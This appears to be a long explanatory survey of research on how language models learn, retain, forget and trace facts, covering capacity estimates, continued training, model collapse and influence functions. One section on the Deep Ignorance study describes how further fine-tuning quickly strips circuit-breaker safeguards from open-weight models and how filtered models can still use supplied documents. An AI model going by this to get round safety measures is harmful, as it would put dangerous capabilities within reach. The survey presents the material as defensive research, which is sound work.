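Even among facts with more than 1,000 joint mentions, 5.2% counted as forgotten, while 8% of those with ten or fewer counted as learned. The model gained the most facts in the last 20,000 steps, even though the learning rate was lowest then. This may be because less training followed that could disturb them. But the best period also depended on the subject. It was steps 80,000 to 100,000 for facts about which country something is in, and steps 60,000 to 80,000 for facts about people's religion.

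### Reciting a biography without being able to use it

In natural text, facts that appear often usually appear in many different sentences, which makes it hard to separate the effect of repetition from that of wording. To separate them, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each. One begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." Each biography gives the person's birth date, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and place of work, in that order.

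They trained small models from scratch on only these biographies, then on questions about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and tested them on the other half. The models had learned the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each detail with more than 99% accuracy, yet they answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A larger model and up to 1,350 passes through the biographies didn't solve the problem.

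Accuracy rose to 96.6% when Allen-Zhu and Li used five versions of each biography, with different wording and sentence order in each. Varying only the wording gave 41%, and putting the original sentences in five different orders gave 70%.

To find out why, they trained a simple classifier to predict each detail from the model's activations at different points in a biography. In the model trained on single biographies, the classifier could identify the employer only 2% of the time until just before the text named the company. The model had learned to predict the employer from everything that came before it, including the birth date and the university. Those details are available when the model recites the biography, but a question contains only the person's name. In the model trained on five shuffled versions, the classifier identified almost every detail as soon as the name appeared.

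The birth date is an exception. It always came straight after the name, and even the model trained on single biographies gave the right date for 33% of the test people. Using a person's full name in every sentence, rather than "she" or "he", also helped. With that change alone, the classifier could identify the employer from the name about half the time. Gottesman and colleagues found a similar pattern in real Wikipedia text, where models were more often right about common facts if the passages used explicit names. Other differences between those passages might explain their result, but Allen-Zhu and Li changed only the names.

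Models can learn usable knowledge from real corpora more easily than this experiment suggests. When Allen-Zhu and Li wrote several biographies for some of the people, the model also got better at answering questions about people with only one. They compare the first group to celebrities, whose many biographies teach the model to attach details to names. Text about famous people might therefore help a model answer questions about obscure ones.

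Adding questions to the biographies from the start also worked. A model trained this way correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the remaining people, even though each had only one biography. Olmo 3 applies the same idea in a real model by including question-answering tasks in midtraining. According to Allen-Zhu and Li, leaving all of this until after pretraining is often too late.

Variety seems to have the same effect in more natural documents. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained models on invented events, written either as documents such as news articles and blog posts or as structured lists of facts. The lists improved the models' answers the least, even though the models had memorised most of them. However, the set of lists was much smaller, so training repeated it more often. Training on the documents also improved scores on questions about events left out of training, so some of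 the gain must have come from the models getting used to the style of the invented material.

### Facts that work in only one direction

A model trained on "A is B" may fail to learn that B is A. Berglund and colleagues named this problem the reversal curse in 2023. In the best-known example, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, often could not name her son.

The training procedure helps explain why a model can learn a fact in one direction but not the other. When a model trains on "Anya Briar Forger worked for Meta Platforms", it learns to give the company a higher probability after the name. It doesn't learn to give the name a higher probability after the company, because the name comes first in the sentence. People see the two directions as logically connected, but the training update only changes the probability of each token given the tokens before it. When the sentence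 is in the prompt, the model can use all of its words at once and can usually answer in either direction.

The problem often goes unnoticed with well-known facts because the corpus states them in both orders. Many pages say that Dante was born in Florence, and many others call Florence the birthplace of Dante. A celebrity's parent is a better test because most texts mention the parent only in connection with the celebrity.

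Famous examples are a poor test of whether the reversal curse persists in recent models. People have written so much about Tom Cruise's mother that newer corpora probably state the relationship in both directions. A model that writes out its reasoning could also get round the problem by listing likely celebrities and recalling each one's mother. A fair test needs new facts that appear in only one order, with no chance to search a list of candidates. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) still cites the reversal curse as evidence that models can recite newly learned facts more easily than use them, but its own questions, put to Qwen3 models from 2025, don't include a reversed form. The cause remains in any model that learns mainly by predicting the next token, so the problem probably persists but is harder to see.

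### How many facts fit

In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used the same kind of invented biographies to measure how many bits of knowledge a model can store. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. Choosing one of 200 birthplaces takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. A birth date takes 16.0 bits, a university 8.2, a subject 6.6 and an employer 8.0. The place of work adds nothing because it follows from the employer. The total is about 47 bits per person, not counting the name.

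By training models of different sizes on more and more people, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models could store about two bits per parameter. The figure was much the same for different architectures, provided that training presented every fact around 1,000 times. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the calculation is:

7 billion parameters × 2 bits = 14 billion bits

14 billion bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 1.75 billion bytes, or 1.75 gigabytes

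If each parameter takes up 16 bits, as is common, the model is a 14-gigabyte file, eight times as large as the 14 billion bits of knowledge it can store. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that 14 billion bits is more than all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, though they estimated this from word counts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports another group's much less optimistic estimate, that memorising every fact in the database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes over the data.

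The two-bit figure is also a best case. With 100 presentations of each fact, capacity fell to about one bit per parameter, or 0.875 gigabytes for the same model. In one experiment where seven of every eight training tokens were useless text, the models stored about 20 times less of the useful material, even though each useful fact still appeared 100 times. With 1,000 presentations, they stored only 1.3 times less.

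Labelling the source was a surprisingly effective remedy. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful passage, the 20-fold loss shrank to a factor of two. They compare this to starting each Wikipedia paragraph with "wikipedia.org". The models learned without explicit instruction that the token marked text worth storing.

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, 7 billion parameters would hold 25.2 billion bits, or 3.15 gigabytes. The estimate comes from models trained on random data, which has no patterns to generalise from, so any success at predicting it must come from memory. It therefore measures how much arbitrary material a model can reproduce, whereas the two-bit estimate describes facts that a model can also use to answer questions. *Incompressible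 Knowledge Probes* overlooks this difference when it calls the 3.6-bit figure a refinement of the two-bit estimate.

In a third kind of test, small transformers learned random labels for examples. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates their capacity at about 0.8 bits per parameter. These figures are useful for comparing models on the same kind of material, but none is a fixed capacity that applies to all material.

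Most real facts appear far fewer than 1,000 times in the training text, so lack of repetition probably limits what a model knows about obscure subjects before lack of capacity does. This fits the LMEnt result that adding parameters did little to improve knowledge of rare facts.

### Adding facts to a finished model

A developer who wants a model to know about a new subject can continue training it on documents about that subject. But the parameters that change also help store older facts, and lowering the loss on the new text does nothing to protect those facts. Pretraining mixes old and new material, so a weakened fact may soon appear again in the training text. In later training on a small set of documents, it may never reappear.

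Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, studied this with Wikipedia pages. They collected 9,171 pages about 100 people and places and replaced the old text with versions from January 2025. They then continued training three models on the new pages and tested them after every pass with ten questions about each subject.

The models kept getting better at predicting text, but their factual recall rose and fell. Mousavi and colleagues checked whether the training had been too short by training Llama 3.2 1B on only the 100 main pages, for 100 passes. Its recall, measured by how many words of the right answer it produced, peaked at 37–38% after three to five passes, then fell to 20–23% while the loss went down and levelled off. Accuracy on general tests unrelated to the pages dropped from 50% to below 30% within ten passes.

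A developer who used the loss to decide when to stop training would therefore have kept a model that had already lost much of what it had learned. One likely reason is that the loss measures how well the model predicts exact wording. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that repeating the same documents first improved predictions on other documents about the same events and later made them worse, while predictions on the training documents kept improving.

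Mousavi and colleagues continued training chat models on plain documents, without the usual conversation format, and changed only a small part of each model, so their result doesn't show that ordinary pretraining has the same problem. The models' general ability also fell, which suggests that some of the lost recall may come from damage to their ability to answer questions at all. Giving the models the right page in the prompt worked better than training on it. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model met the researchers' standard for knowing 43 of the 100 subjects after its best training run and 73 when given the right page.

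O'Neill and colleagues invented facts, such as that zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C, and trained Qwen3-4B on 20 of them, one after another. One version of the training repeated the same statement in two formats, while the other used 24 examples that reworded the fact, asked about it, gave a consequence or contrasted it with ordinary knowledge. To answer correctly, the model had to draw the right conclusion from the fact. For example, if asked whether a zorvathine container would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen, it had to say that the cold would melt the container.

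After training on the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts if training had used repeated statements, and 46% if it had used varied examples. This may be because varied examples store a fact more securely. To test this, O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on one fact and then on ten others, using each kind of training for the original fact and for the later ones. The table shows how many questions about the original fact the model still answered correctly.

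| Training on the original fact | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How well the model retained a fact depended on how it was trained on later facts, and hardly at all on how it had learned the original one. Training on varied examples of a new fact made that fact easier to use and also protected older facts. Part of the reason may be that repeating one statement moved the parameters further than the same number of steps on varied examples, which O'Neill and colleagues didn't correct for. They also added a penalty for overlap between the changes for different facts. This reduced the overlap but barely changed accuracy, which rose from 44.4% to 46.7%.

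Some of the forgotten facts had left traces in the model. O'Neill and colleagues looked at facts that the model had learned from repeated statements but could no longer answer any question about correctly. Learning such a fact had raised the probability the model gave to a plain statement of it, and a median of 69% of that increase remained after the model had learned all 20 facts. In about 69% of the wrong answers, the model gave something from a fact it had learned later, so at least part of the problem seems to be that newer facts interfere with recalling older ones.

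This doesn't prove that the old facts are still there in a form the model could use. A statement can become more probable because the model retains some of its words or its style, and O'Neill and colleagues didn't show that anyone could recover the answers. The training also did wider damage, lowering the model's average score on a set of mathematics, knowledge and formatting tasks from 81.0% to 62.3% even with varied examples.

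### Why a model's knowledge can end before its cutoff

A model's effective cutoff, the date up to which it reliably knows about a subject, can be months or years before its stated one.

One reason is that people keep writing about an event long after it happens. A law passed a week before the cutoff may appear in only a few news reports, while one passed five years earlier also appears in court decisions, textbooks and encyclopedia articles. If 1,000 sentences will eventually mention a fact but only ten exist at the cutoff, the formula gives Christoph and colleagues' most efficient model a 34% chance of answering correctly, compared with 62% if it had all 1,000. The exact numbers wouldn't apply to a large commercial model, but more mentions should also improve its chances.

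Old pages also stay in the corpus. A web archive may contain copies of the same page from many years, and other websites may have copied it without updating it. If a football club changed its manager shortly before the cutoff, nine pages might name the old manager and one the new. As with Berlin and Hamburg in the earlier example, a model that doesn't take dates into account would learn to give the old manager a probability of 0.9, so it will usually give the outdated answer even though the corpus contains the correct one.

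The effective cutoff therefore differs between subjects. It may be close to the stated date for a major election, which produces thousands of articles within hours, and much earlier for the population of a small town. A developer can move it later by removing old copies or including more recent text, but giving new pages extra weight also changes what else the model learns.

### When models write the training text

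A growing share of the text available for training comes from language models. If a model writes from memory, its text can contain only what it has learned and happens to produce. Common facts will appear often, but a rare one may not appear at all.

Imagine that a fact appears in one of every 10,000 documents, and that a model reproduces this frequency perfectly. If the model writes a new corpus of 10,000 documents, the fact will appear once on average. But the chance that none of them contains it is:

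(1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.37

A second model trained only on the new corpus cannot learn a fact that is missing from it. If each model writes the corpus for the next, the chance that the fact has disappeared reaches about 53% after two rounds and 84% after ten. Researchers call this kind of loss over successive generations model collapse. Facts and styles that were rare in the original text disappear first, and the generated text becomes more uniform.

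The calculation overestimates the model, because models don't reproduce rare facts at their original frequency. Models often fail to recall such facts, as Kandpal and colleagues found, and developers usually set models to favour probable words. But developers don't have to train only on the previous model's output. If the original documents stay in the corpus, the fact can't disappear from it, though it may become a smaller part of the whole. If a developer adds nine model-written documents for every original one and none of them mentions the fact, its share of the corpus falls to a tenth of what it was.

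Text written by models can also make rare facts easier to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend using a small model to rewrite important documents with different wording and sentence order, the same changes that made the biographies in their experiments usable. The small model takes the facts from the document in its prompt, so it doesn't need to have learned them already. An obscure biography that appeared once in the original corpus could then appear in five versions. But if the small model gets a date wrong in all five, a model trained on them will learn the wrong date just as well.

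## What does a model lose when documents are left out, and can its knowledge be traced to documents?

The most direct way to find out what a set of documents teaches a model is to train it twice, once with them and once without. Kandpal and colleagues did this to check that frequency affects what a model learns. More recent experiments have removed a whole subject, single facts, or nearly every name from the corpus.

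### Removing a whole subject

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a developer can keep a model from learning about areas of biology that have dangerous uses. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, one on the complete corpus and the others on filtered versions.

The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of the technical terms that another language model had picked out of about 24,000 documents on the subject. The strong version removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% of those in midtraining. The weak version did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it used a small classifier to check the flagged documents, and it removed only 4.96% of all midtraining documents. To make up for the missing text, the filtered models were trained on the remaining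 text for slightly more than one pass.

O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so the strong filter must have discarded a lot of harmless science. Even so, they found no drop in scores on tests of common sense, reading and 53 academic subjects outside the filtered area. They accept that standard tests may miss other side effects.

The researchers took their questions about the removed subject from an existing multiple-choice test that was easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer gave 46% accuracy, against 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version that compares the probability the model gives to each answer, without showing it the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version. On the multiple-choice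 version, they did worse than the unfiltered model, though some models with other safeguards scored even lower.

The main alternative to filtering is to train a model on everything and suppress the subject afterwards. One of the best methods, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's activations when the subject comes up. But once a model's parameters are public, anyone can continue training it, and a few hundred steps are usually enough to undo such safeguards. In these experiments, circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia text. The same training left the filtered models' scores on the subject unchanged. Suppressed knowledge therefore seems to stay in the parameters, much like the traces of forgotten facts that O'Neill and colleagues found, while a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning.

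O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the subject to the filtered models, using 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards had lasted. But this training used only one token for every 1,800 in the original run and took about 17 hours on two processors, so a determined person could continue for much longer. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to get than computing time, because the documents and questions used in this kind of research cost over $200,000 to produce.

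The filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the right abstract. Filtering had removed the knowledge of the subject stored in their weights, but they could still understand text about it, presumably because models learn to read from the rest of their training text. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore be no safer than an unfiltered one, at least for information that is easy to find. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts. No combination of defences worked against an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the documents.

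Filtering also works less well against bad behaviour than against specific knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text without toxic and harmful material, and these models did not consistently resist further training on such material. They speculate that the difference arises because scientific facts are precise and come from a small number of documents, while a model can produce insults or agree to a harmful request without precise knowledge.

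### Removing single facts and names

A single fact can be harder to remove than a whole subject, because the rest of the corpus may contain enough clues for a model to infer it. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) starts with a model of 572 million parameters trained only on English text and code. The researchers continued training it on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, using several versions of the text, each with different sentences missing. They then tested the resulting models on 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died. Each question had four tempting wrong answers, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

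| Persian training text | Share of text removed | Correct answers in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0% |
| Complete | 0% | 46.6% |
| Random sentences removed, but none about the 500 facts | 7.79% | 47.2% |
| Sentences naming both subject and answer removed | 0.61% | 40.0% |
| All sentences naming the subject removed | 8.50% | 32.4% |

In the control, removing about 8% of the text at random made no real difference, so the drop of 14 percentage points in the last row comes from the particular sentences that were missing.

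Removing the sentences that named both the subject and the answer caused less than half of that drop. Oji and colleagues suspect that the model also connects names across sentences. A page might say, "Einstein spent his last years in New Jersey. He died in Princeton in 1955." Neither sentence names both Einstein and Princeton, so this filter would keep both. The studies in the previous section that counted joint mentions sentence by sentence will also have missed some of the text from which the model learned a fact.

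Because the Persian text no longer mentioned the subject, any remaining knowledge of it had to come mostly from English. In Persian, the model was right about 39.9% of the facts it got right in English and 24.4% of those it got wrong. The model with no Persian training showed almost no gap, so some knowledge crosses between the languages, but most doesn't. Facts were more likely to cross if their subjects were common in the English text.

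Oji and colleagues also tried replacing the removed sentences with neutral ones that named the subject but gave no facts. Accuracy fell further, to 28.0%, perhaps because the repeated sentences taught the model to associate each name with text that contained no facts. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) instead kept the facts and replaced the names of people, places and organisations with labels such as PERSON184. Each name had the same label throughout a document but not across documents. They trained pairs of models with between 135 million and 3 billion parameters, one on the original text and one on the anonymous version.

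Models of every size trained on the anonymous text answered factual questions at close to chance level when they had no source text to consult. This happened even though the software that found the names had missed 10–13% of them. The corpus still contained most of its sentences about births, jobs and capitals, but the models had no stable names to attach these facts to. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model has to connect each detail to a name.

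The same models did better than those trained on ordinary text when the answer was in the prompt. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, accuracy on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, was 56.7% with anonymised training text and 49.8% with ordinary text. Cohen and colleagues conclude that a model with fewer facts in its parameters relies more on the text it is given. That may be right, but the test also used the labels, which mark names as people, places or organisations and so narrow down the possible answers to a question beginning with "who". The experiment would be more convincing if the ordinary models had received the same labels.

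Training two models from scratch is expensive. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method that repeats only part of pretraining. Suppose a copy of a model saved at step 10,000 can't name the capital of France, but a copy saved at step 11,000 can. A researcher finds the documents from those 1,000 steps that mention both France and Paris, edits them so that none mentions both, and trains the earlier copy on the edited text. If the new copy gets the capital wrong, the original documents were at least part of the reason the step-11,000 copy got it right.

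The experiments by Nadkarni and colleagues support the idea that joint mentions help a model learn a fact, but neither joint mentions nor documents found with a search engine fully explained what the model had learned. The method measures only the effect of text from step 10,000 onward. The model may have learned most of what it knows about Paris from earlier text, which the edited run leaves unchanged.

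### Influence functions

Each retraining run can test the effect of leaving out only one set of documents. To find out which of 100 million documents a model learned a fact from, a researcher would have to retrain it 100 million times, leaving out a different document each time.

Influence functions estimate the same effects from a single trained model. They come from 1970s statistics, and researchers adapted them to neural networks in 2017. The method calculates the direction in which the parameters would start to move if a document counted slightly less in training. It then assumes that they would keep moving in a straight line until the document no longer counted at all.

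Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula. With q for the text whose prediction the researcher wants to explain and z for a training document, it is:

influence of z on q = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

change in the loss on q if z is removed ≈ influence of z on q / n

A positive result means that removing the document would raise the loss, so the document helped the model predict q.

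A simple example is a model that learns to guess a number. Its training data are 2, 4 and 9, and its only parameter, θ, is its guess. The loss on a number z is half the squared difference between the guess and the number, ½(θ − z)². The average loss over the training data is lowest when θ is their mean, 5. A researcher wants to know how removing the 9 would affect the model's loss on a new number, 1. The table shows what each symbol stands for in this case.

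| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The parameters after training | 5 |
| z | The training document to remove | 9 |
| q | The text whose prediction needs explaining | 1 |
| n | The number of training documents | 3 |
| ∇L(z) | The gradient: how fast the loss on z changes as each parameter increases | 5 − 9 = −4 |
| ∇L(q) | The same for q | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| ᵀ | Multiply two lists entry by entry and add the results | Ordinary multiplication |
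| H | The Hessian: how fast the gradient of the average training loss changes as the parameters change | 1 |
| H⁻¹ | The inverse of H, which converts a push on the parameters into a movement | 1 |

The first thing to estimate is how far the parameter would move:

change in θ ≈ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) / n = 1 × (−4) / 3 ≈ −1.33

The estimated new guess is therefore 5 − 1.33, or about 3.67. The true answer is 3, the mean of 2 and 4. For the loss on the number 1, the formula estimates a change of 4 × 1 × (−4) / 3, or about −5.33. The loss actually falls from 8 to 2, a change of −6.

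The estimate is too small because it uses the value of H from before the removal. Without the 9, only two numbers determine the mean, so it moves further than the formula predicts. For a mean of n numbers, the error in the estimated movement is always 1/n of the true movement, which is a third for three numbers and a millionth for a million.

Neural networks have no such simple rule. The formula assumes that the loss surface is shaped like a bowl and that training has reached the bottom. Developers usually stop training earlier, and the surface has some directions that are flat and others that curve downwards. Along a flat direction, H is close to zero and its inverse is very large, so a small push appears to move the parameters a long way. Researchers can prevent this by adding a positive number to H, but Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the result then no longer estimates the effect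 of removing the document.

The quantity the formula is supposed to estimate is itself unstable. Training on the same documents in a different order produces different parameters, and this difference can hide the effect of a single document. The effects of documents also don't add up. If 50 documents state a fact, the model may lose the fact when all 50 are removed, even if removing any one of them would change almost nothing.

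Finally, H is too big to compute. It has an entry for every pair of parameters, so for a small model with 100 million parameters it has 10¹⁶ entries. Every method that works for language models replaces H with an approximation, which adds further error.

### Do influence functions find the right text?

Influence functions can be wrong in many ways, so they need testing against documents whose effect is already known. Sindlinger and colleagues separated all the training sentences with a certain property from the rest of the corpus. They trained one model on everything and another without those sentences, to confirm that the sentences had taught the model something. They then checked whether influence functions picked out the same sentences.

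Four of the properties were grammatical; for example, a model has to learn that "The boy hurt himself" is correct and "The boy hurt herself" isn't. The rest were facts about pairs of names, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. The models used the small and medium versions of GPT-2, an older design from OpenAI, and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. Another model, used to test facts, trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

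The second step was difficult for facts. Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences that named both halves of a fact, and sentences that named only one half if that name was fairly rare. The model trained on unfiltered Wikipedia text had learned about 660 (20.5%) of the 3,221 facts that its corpus mentioned at least ten times. Filtering removed only 261 of these, leaving about 400. The filtered model may have guessed these from other clues, or the filter may have missed other ways of writing the names. Filtering also corrected some mistakes. With fewer sentences about Warsaw, for instance, the model no longer chose Warsaw over Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

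For the third step, Sindlinger and colleagues used only facts and grammatical examples that the full model had learned and the filtered model had not. They compared three approximations of H. The simplest, GradSim, leaves H out and measures whether two texts push the parameters in similar directions. TrackStar estimates H from how the gradients vary across examples, and K-FAC approximates it one layer at a time. Each method ranked about five million sentences by how much more each sentence supported a correct statement than an incorrect one.

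They also tried BM25, a standard search method that uses no model. It ranks sentences by the words they share with the query and gives more weight to rare words.

For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the right property. The figure was at most 51% for two of the other grammatical rules and 30% for the rule about "himself" and "herself". For facts, it was at most 35% in the openly licensed text and 26% in Wikipedia. These results are far better than chance, since the right sentences for any one fact make up a tiny part of the five million. But they are too unreliable to show that a particular sentence taught the model a particular fact.

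BM25 scored 100% on "himself" and "herself", where matching the one word that differs is enough. It did about as well as the best influence method on one other rule and worse on everything else, including facts. The comparison on facts is unfair to BM25 because the correct and incorrect statements differed only in the answer, so it was in effect searching for sentences about France, for example, rather than about France and Paris. It did much better when it searched for the correct statement alone. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite earlier work in which BM25 succeeded more often than TrackStar at finding sentences that state a fact.

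Instead of the expected sentences, K-FAC mostly chose ones that contained only one of the two names. For facts in the Wikipedia model, these made up 66% of the top ten, while 19% contained both names. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." K-FAC may have been wrong. Or the model may have learned to favour Buenos Aires in general, without learning a fact about it, and K-FAC correctly traced this tendency to sentences that mention the city. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because it removed groups of sentences and never tested the effect of the individual sentences that K-FAC had ranked highly.

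### Why repeated facts are hard to trace

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided some of this uncertainty in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* by using invented facts, so the documents stating each fact were its only possible source. They trained Qwen3.5-4B on documents describing made-up functions, each of which always returns the same value, and varied the number of documents per function. They then counted how many of those documents each attribution method ranked at the top.

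The influence method TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact had one document, but less than 10% when each fact had 50. For EK-FAC, another influence method, the share fell from 70% to 45%. When the corpus also contained irrelevant documents worded like the test question, TRAK found almost none of the right ones. BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the question, did well throughout, but each function in the test had a unique name. This makes word matching much easier than for a fact about Paris, which many documents mention.

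Repetition would make a perfect method's job harder too, because each of 50 similar documents has only a small effect of its own. But Yu and colleagues also found a fault that they could fix. The gradient for a token shrinks as the model becomes more confident about it:

gradient of the ordinary loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss

Here p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, and the log-odds loss is −log[p / (1 − p)]. If the model already gives the answer a probability of 0.99, the factor is 0.01. Once the model has learned a fact well, the token that states it therefore adds almost nothing to the influence score, which comes mostly from the other words in the document.

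Yu and colleagues replaced the ordinary gradient with the log-odds version and used only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact and misleading extra documents, this raised the share of correct documents that a simple gradient method found from 1% to 100%. Across several methods and datasets, the gain was 35 to 72 percentage points. The new gradient also helped on an existing benchmark that checks results by retraining, so the improvement isn't limited to invented functions.

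Removing the documents that a method identifies is a more practical test, and influence functions have done less well on it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied whether chat models decline to answer unanswerable questions. They used influence functions to choose 2.5% of the supervised fine-tuning examples, then retrained four models with those examples either deleted or counted twice. The effects were weak, inconsistent and sometimes in the wrong direction.

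Rewriting the answers in the same examples had a much larger effect, whether the new answers declined the question or attempted it. It also worked better than rewriting random examples. So the scores identified examples where a change would matter, but they couldn't reliably predict the effect of deleting them, which is what the formula is supposed to estimate.

Part of the difficulty may be that a whole document is too large a unit. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) describes a study of toxic language in a small model. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half of all the documents reduced it by 33% but damaged the model's general ability. Suppressing only the most harmful clusters of tokens, about 2% of the text, reduced toxicity to between a tenth and a quarter of its original level, with little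 loss of fluency.

### Stating a fact and teaching it

Matlin and colleagues distinguish between text that supports what a model has written and text that shaped the model. A search for "Dante was born in Florence" can find pages that support the statement, but it can't show that a given page affected the model, which might have learned the fact from hundreds of other pages and would give the same answer without that one.

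Text can also help a model know a fact that the text doesn't state. Allen-Zhu and Li's models got better at answering questions about obscure people after training on several biographies of other people. Some of the Persian answers in Oji and colleagues' study relied on English text, so a search of the Persian corpus would miss their source.

Word matching is still useful, because it is fast and anyone can check the result. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, looks for long word-for-word matches between a model's answer and its training text. A match proves that the words were in the corpus. A long, unusual match is also good evidence that the model is repeating memorized text, but a match for a short, common phrase is evidence of very little. The tool can also miss a document that states the same fact in other words.

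Influence functions are meant to identify which documents cause a model's answers, but they can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. It would be reckless, for example, to use their scores alone to decide which authors to pay for a model's answers. The scores are better used to choose a group of documents for a retraining experiment, which can show whether the group mattered.

### What outsiders can check

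All of these methods need access to the training data, and most also need the model's parameters. Outsiders can search the training corpus of an open model such as Olmo 3. Repeating part of pretraining, as Nadkarni and colleagues did, also requires copies of the model saved during training and the exact order of the data. Even fairly open projects withhold some material. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and filtering code but not the documents they had removed, because of what those documents contained.

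Some jurisdictions now require companies that keep their training data secret to publish summaries of it. According to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026), a California law in force since 1 January 2026 requires developers of generative AI to provide a "high-level summary" covering 12 categories. These include the types of data, how the developer obtained and filtered them, and whether they contain copyrighted, private or synthetic material. The European Union's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content.

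The first disclosures were vague. OpenAI's lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers, but copyright holders can't tell from it whether their work is included. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, challenged the California law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

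Orr argues that more detailed lists still wouldn't make companies accountable, because they would show what is in a dataset but not why someone put it there. For instance, a company's web crawler visits some pages before others, and research suggests that the order can favour older, well-connected English-language sites. Readers of a summary couldn't see or challenge such choices. O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar gap in safety filtering, where several leading developers had mentioned removing harmful text from their training data, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked.

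Orr is right that a list of sources can't explain a developer's choices, but he may underestimate how useful a searchable one would be. With one, an author could check whether a book was in the corpus, and a researcher could count how often a fact appeared. Outsiders can do neither with the current summaries, but they can question the model or try to make it recite a passage. If the model recites a long passage exactly, without copying it from a web search, that is strong evidence that the passage was in the training text. Failure to recite it proves little, because a model can learn from a document without memorising its wording.

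## What does a model believe when its sources disagree or are false?

Suppose one local newspaper reports that the council has approved a new bridge, and another reports that it hasn't. The first is right about such things 90% of the time and the second 60%. A reader had no idea of the answer before opening either one.

If the council did approve the bridge, the first paper is right and the second wrong. Provided the papers make their mistakes independently, the probability of that is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. If the council didn't, the first is wrong and the second right, with a probability of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The probability that the first paper is right is therefore:

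0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06) ≈ 0.86

The weaker paper lowers the reader's confidence only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.86.

Now suppose that the reader finds the second paper's article on six websites and mistakes them for six independent witnesses, each right 60% of the time. The first paper favours yes by 9 to 1. Each website favours no by 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1, so six of them favour it by 1.5⁶, or about 11.4, to 1:

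9 / (9 + 11.4) ≈ 0.44

The reader now leans towards no, which is a mistake. The websites all copied one article, so there is still only one weak source, and the right figure is still 0.86. Leaning towards no would be correct if six reporters had gone to the council meeting and come back with the same answer. Repeated reports support a claim only to the extent that the sources could have been wrong independently of each other. Many real cases fall in between, such as two reporters who both went to the meeting but relied on the same press release.

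A language model's training loss doesn't distinguish true text from false text, so nine outdated pages about a football manager can outweigh one correct page. Developers remove many exact duplicates before training, but reworded copies are harder to find. A model could still do better than counting copies if it learned which sources had been right about other things.

To study this, researchers need a test of belief that doesn't depend on a model's internals. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) say that a model believes a fact when it behaves as if it believes it. This is close to the working definition of knowledge, except that the fact doesn't have to be true.

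### Learning which sources have been reliable

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training can teach a model to absorb more from a source with a good record. The experiment used Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and a database of 4,000 famous people with six questions about each, such as when they were born and what they did.

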